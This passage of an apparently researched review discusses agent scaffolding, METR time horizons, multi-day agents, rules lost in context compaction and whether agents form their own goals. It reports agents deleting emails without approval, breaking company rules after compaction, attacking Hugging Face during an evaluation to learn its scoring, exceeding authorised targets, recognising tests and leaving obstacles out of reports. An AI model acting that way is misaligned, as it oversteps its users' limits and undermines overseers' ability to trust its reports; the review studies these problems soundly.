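In one version, the search for a harness stops when the best score on the training tasks hasn't improved for a set number of rounds. Mirtaheri and colleagues report that the method's developers found performance was limited by the harness in some subjects and by the weights in others. That fits the legal example, where the harness seems to have limited performance at first and the weights later in the same experiment.

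Changing only the scaffolding or only the weights at each step can miss improvements that require changing both. Suppose the maintenance agent fixes 40 per cent of bugs. Adding a notes file lowers this to 38 per cent, because the file takes up space in the context and the model rarely uses it well. Training without the file leaves the rate at 40 per cent, but training with the file would raise it to 60 per cent. A procedure that accepts only immediate improvements rejects the notes file, so the model is never trained to use it.

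### Whether training absorbs the scaffolding

Developers often expect models to take over the work of scaffolding. Chain of thought is a clear precedent. It began as a prompting technique, and developers later trained models to do it. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize expects the best ideas from harnesses to be built into models too.

Some of Astra's behaviour fits this. On the Standard harness, it wrote notes in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, how they worked and which moves to make next. ARC Prize also tried it in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code. There, it wrote programs for each game to read the board, predict what would happen and plan moves. In a maze game with moving guards, it wrote a program to check its predictions against what it saw. DreamTeam's designers had built their harness around this kind of working model, whereas Astra made its own when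 it could run code.

Checking the agent's work is another example. Voyager's software had a separate step for this, but Mirtaheri and colleagues trained an agent with reinforcement learning that came to check its own work more often without such a step.

In most of the available comparisons, newer models gain more from a good harness than older ones do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if training were generally teaching models to do what scaffolding does. The Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved harness added 30 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and 40.5 to its successor's. With the minimal harness, the newer model did no better than the older one. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, though, and developers have trained later ones much more heavily to use tools.

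The ARC-AGI-3 results support the same conclusion. Retained reasoning and compaction recovered about 29 per cent of the points that GPT-5.6 Sol had been missing on the public games. The Provider Adapter recovered 96 per cent of the points that Astra had been missing on the unpublished games at maximum effort. The comparison is rough because the games differ, but nothing suggests that Astra benefited less from the memory, and it probably had more useful information to retain. However, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with only its own notes, well above Sol's 38.3 per cent with the better memory, so a new model can raise scores more than a better harness.

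Whether training can replace a piece of scaffolding depends on what that piece does. Training can build a procedure, such as making a plan or checking an answer, into the weights because the procedure is useful in many tasks. The weights can't contain the rules of a game that the model first encounters after they are frozen, or Monday's discovery about Windows. Some other part of the system has to store that information, even if the model has become very good at deciding what to write down. Training also can't replace the loop that runs the model's commands.

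## What deployed agents show about keeping and forming goals

By late 2026, companies and researchers were running language-model agents for days at a time. These runs show that agents can finish much longer assigned tasks than before, though they often lose some of their instructions. There is much less evidence that any agent has pursued a goal of its own.

### How long a task an agent can finish

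METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. For most of its tasks, it pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. One way to write such a curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

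Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $k$ sets how steeply the curve falls, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent has an even chance of success.

Suppose $h$ is 16 hours and $k$ is 1. The agent then has an 80% chance of completing a 4-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 32-hour task. The task would have to be about ten minutes long for the agent to have a 99% chance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't give 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

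The 50% horizon was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR added the second result in May and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To estimate the horizon, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails. Once an agent completes most of the longest tasks, one lucky success or one faulty task can move the estimate by many hours.

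In November, METR updated its time-horizon measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

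An agent's horizon measures the difficulty of a single task, and agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so a long horizon doesn't show that an agent can keep a goal for a long time. METR also says that a thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task. Maintaining a software project for years might consist mostly of short repairs, each well within an agent's horizon. The horizon wouldn't measure whether the agent still followed its original instructions at the thousandth repair.

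Real work also differs from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have a clear test of success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from internal company data that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task, and by one estimate an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave a gap of three or four times. Unclear requests and missing background may explain much of the rest, and a maintenance agent would face both.

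### Agents that work for days

*How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills*, a guide from NVIDIA, describes a long technical job done by a programming agent running on GPT-5.5. The agent set up the software for a training experiment, created a task in which a small model had to count objects in pictures, and trained the model on it, raising its accuracy from 25.0 to 96.9 per cent. Because the agent made the task itself, the result is better evidence of its ability to run a whole project than of the problem's difficulty.

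People still set the goal, reviewed milestones, steered the strategy and made the final decision. They also gave the agent instructions for keeping notes, because it might not know how to recover the project's objective after a long session, a compaction or a lost connection.

Some users report that newer models need less of this help. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), based on early access and more than 20 billion tokens of use, describes the model as staying coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. This is an impression from enthusiastic users, though, who didn't measure how often the agent departed from its instructions.

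In a test by the evaluation company Vals AI, GPT-6 Astra played Minecraft for 141 hours and got further than any earlier AI system. It then lost its best equipment and its respawn point in an explosion, and spent the next several hours doing little but farming potatoes, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. Growing food is a sensible subgoal in Minecraft, but at some point it stops helping the player progress. Observers said the model seemed defeated. A simpler explanation is that its context now contained a record of failure, which made safe, familiar actions more likely, but we can't tell from one run which explanation is right.

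Agents can also become less careful as a session goes on. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), agents analysed data over many turns with a user. On average, they took 4.3 fewer steps per turn late in a task than early on, and relied more on what they had already built. As in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, some of the steps they skipped were probably unnecessary, but others might have caught an early mistake.

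The researchers then reset the agent's working environment once during each task. Scores rose on tasks where the agent had done badly without a reset and fell on tasks where it had done well. This is plausible, since a reset can remove good work as well as bad. But some of the pattern may be due to chance, because the researchers grouped the tasks by their scores without a reset, and unusually low or high scores tend to move back toward the average on a second run.

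Froger and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in *No Reset*, a paper still under peer review. According to Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, they turned two existing benchmarks into long sequences of tasks and let history, files and errors build up. Agents that did well on separate tasks were less reliable on these sequences. The team then trained the model on whole sequences with reinforcement learning, so that it could learn how its early actions affected later tasks. Reliability improved, including on kinds of tasks not used in training. This suggests that some of the difficulty comes from how developers train models, and that changing the weights can reduce it without changing the architecture.

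Keeping old material also has benefits. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five research agents with and without memory of earlier tasks. All five made faster progress with memory, mainly because they found a first working solution sooner, but their final results were not consistently better. Memory might likewise save the maintenance agent a lot of time on each repair without improving the repairs.

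### Rules that disappear from summaries

An agent can keep its main goal but lose the conditions attached to it. This often happens during compaction because anything the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model later in the session (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that the goal and the agent's progress usually survive compaction, because the agent can reread its files. Rules that exist only in the conversation are lost more often. Of three rules, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. If every compaction had removed a third of the remaining rules, almost none would have survived all ten. Rules therefore seem more likely to survive later compactions once they are in the first summary.

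In records of real programming sessions, the summaries made when compacting context dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. Forcing models with very large context windows to compact earlier hardly changed their benchmark scores, so a company that looked only at completed tasks could easily miss this problem.

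*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. The agent obeyed at first. After its context was compacted, the user asked it to continue, and it deleted ten emails without approval. It was still pursuing the assigned goal of clearing the inbox, but had lost the condition that it wait for approval.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often agents break a rule after compaction, when their context is summarised. Each agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then did some other work, and finally received a request to do something the rule forbade. With the rule in the context, none of the seven models broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30 per cent of trials, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Models that had never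 received a rule did the forbidden thing 47 per cent of the time, so a single compaction removed nearly two-thirds of the rules' effect.

To find out why, Chen had three other models judge whether the rule was still in the summary in 81 of these trials. By majority vote, it had survived in 18, and the agent never broke it. In the other 63, the agent broke it 40 per cent of the time. If $s$ is the share of summaries that keep the rule, the overall rate of violations should therefore be about

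$$v = 0.40 \times (1 - s)$$

Chen also varied the word limit on the summaries. With a limit of 15 words, 23 per cent of summaries kept the rule. The formula predicts violations in 31 per cent of trials, and they occurred in 28 per cent. With a limit of 300 words, 88 per cent kept the rule. The formula predicts violations in 5 per cent of trials, and they occurred in 7 per cent. The loss of the rule thus seems to explain nearly all of the violations.

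The type of rule also mattered. The table shows how far compaction raised the rate of violations.

| Rule | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
| Send no email outside the company | 62 |
| Send status reports through one channel | 43 |
| Spend no more than $100 | 43 |
| Deploy only in one region | 33 |
| Do not delete the production database | 14 |
| Do not read secret keys | 10 |
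| Do not disclose a customer's social security number | 0 |
| Do not switch off audit logging | 0 |

The first five are rules that may vary by company, so the model can learn them only from its context. The last four are general safety norms, which models often learn in training and follow without being told. A frozen network can keep such a norm through any number of compactions because the norm is in its weights.

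Violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the five company rules in 7 per cent of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's. It had seemed more faithful to its instructions mostly because of how it summarized them.

These tests used deliberately short summaries, so violations may be rarer in practice. Violations fell to zero when Chen's software put the rule back into the context after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens. A company could do the same with a rule that its maintenance agent must never change a customer's database without asking.

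Memory can also turn a passing remark into a lasting instruction. An opinion article in Mint describes agents that keep choosing the cheapest option because a user once mentioned a budget. Researchers who scanned 6,062 software tools for agents found 608 with settings that a remembered preference could affect in this way. The agent would be following an assigned goal that the user no longer wanted, or had never meant as a general rule. The article recommends keeping the agent's mandate outside its own memory, so that the mandate prevails when the two conflict.

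### Steps that nobody asked for

Agents routinely choose their own subgoals. In the NVIDIA example, people asked for a better model, and the agent decided which software problems to fix and which experiments to run. The user would want most of these subgoals. The harder cases are subgoals that help with the assigned task but go beyond what anyone authorised.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and METR judged that the agents had mainly sought to learn how the evaluation was scored. Knowing this would help them get a high score, so it was a subgoal that nobody had asked for. It may also reflect their training, if that rewarded high scores on automatic checks.

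OpenAI later built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, while GPT-6 Astra never did. If the result holds in other settings, training can change which subgoals a model adopts.

OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models, which is a reason for caution about the results. Zvi also argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6 Astra was very good at recognising when it was being evaluated, sometimes without saying so. A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than at work. OpenAI also found that the next versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. To judge whether an agent kept to its goal, evaluators should therefore check its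 actions as well as its reports.

### Who chooses the research question

Research is a good place to look for goals that agents form themselves because it involves choosing which questions to study, though so far people mostly make that choice. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. It added that "people still set our research priorities".

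Anthropic reported in the same month that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Leading a project is also different from deciding that it is worth doing, since a person can lead a project from start to finish after a manager has assigned it.

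METR has since studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Naam, METR estimated that the company's internal measure of capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, and judged that research done with AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Under either explanation, a faster pace isn't evidence of who picked the projects. OpenAI's decision to place GPT-6.2 Astra in its "High" category for AI self-improvement isn't either, because it is a judgment about the model's capabilities.

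Two other tests come closer to testing whether agents can choose goals. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when someone chooses a new research direction.

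Both tests suggest that current agents have weak judgment about what is worth pursuing, at least by experts' standards. They don't show that agents can't form goals, because people assigned the task in each test, and an agent with weak judgment could still have goals of its own.

### Thirteen agents without a task

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, tested what an agent does when nobody gives it anything specific to do. They used Claude Opus 4.7 in an ordinary programming assistant and connected it to a body on a simulated island. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, but no score and no way to win. Each run worked as follows:

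1. The software sent the message "Begin".
2. The agent read descriptions of its surroundings and issued commands to move, jump, or pick up, place and throw objects.
3. Whenever it stopped, the software told it to continue.
4. Every hour, the software cleared the context and restored the island to its original state. The agent's memory files remained.

Thirteen copies ran for 30 hours each. They climbed hills, built towers, invented versions of basketball and bowling, and ran experiments on the island's physics. One threw the ring into the ocean and then built a heart out of blocks as a memorial to it. Another drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of each session it read a list of its earlier figures and chose something new, such as an anchor or a butterfly. It had set itself this project and used its files to continue it from one context to the next.

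The agents also learned useful things. Cloos and colleagues later gave them specific goals, with one hour per goal, and compared them with thirteen new agents that had the same model but empty memories.

| Result in one hour | After 30 hours on the island | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Average number of objects placed on the highest point | 10.3 | 3.5 |
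| Failed to throw a block onto the highest point | 3 of 13 | More than half |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers. To build a third, an agent had to know that throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. When the researchers deleted this technique from one agent's files, that agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other goals stayed the same. Six agents had also found that a block thrown mid-jump goes much higher, which the island's designers hadn't known.

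Files could preserve mistakes as well. One agent had wrongly recorded that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted the note. The experienced agents did no better than new ones at building a single tall tower, and two of them did worse than every new agent.

The agents chose activities, returned to them for many hours and got better at some of them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a frozen network can only carry out tasks people specify. They also come closer to meeting the last condition for curiosity, choosing what to investigate, than the systems Amayuelas and colleagues reviewed.

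It is less clear that the agents originated the goals themselves, partly because of their instructions. They had a file describing them as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring and learning, and an experiment on the island's physics is a subgoal of doing what that file describes. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file and with a shorter system prompt, which removes much of this influence but not the influence of training.

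The loop also helped keep the agents going. Without it, the model would have ended its turn and done nothing more. Some agents answered several requests to continue with a single dot, which suggests that their persistence came partly from the software. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) turns this kind of loop into a product. People decided that its agent should keep thinking even when no one has sent it a message, though the agent may choose whatever subject it finds interesting.

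Training is the other likely source. Agents running on Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high on measures of play as those running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so the tendency depends on the model. Bowling, hearts and constellations are also common in human writing. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the behaviour came from pretraining and how much from later rewards for being active and finishing things.

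The memorial to the ring is perhaps the best candidate for a self-originated goal. Nobody assigned it, and it is hard to see how it helped the model explore or learn. It fits the definition about as well as the spare keys that Langosco and colleagues' network collected, and unlike collecting keys, building a memorial was not something training had rewarded in the same form. But people build memorials, and the model's training text described them. We cannot confidently say of any goal described here that it came from neither the prompt nor the training.

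Such a case may be too much to ask for, since human goals also have outside sources. It is more useful to ask whether a goal an agent has chosen affects its later behaviour. On the island, the effect seems to have been small, since the experienced agents did well when given new goals, and their old projects evidently didn't interfere much. Researchers could test this further with the agent that drew a new figure every hour. They could give it an unrelated job with time to spare, remove the file that describes it as curious, and see whether it went back to drawing. Deleting its list of figures would then show whether the project was stored anywhere other than in its notes.
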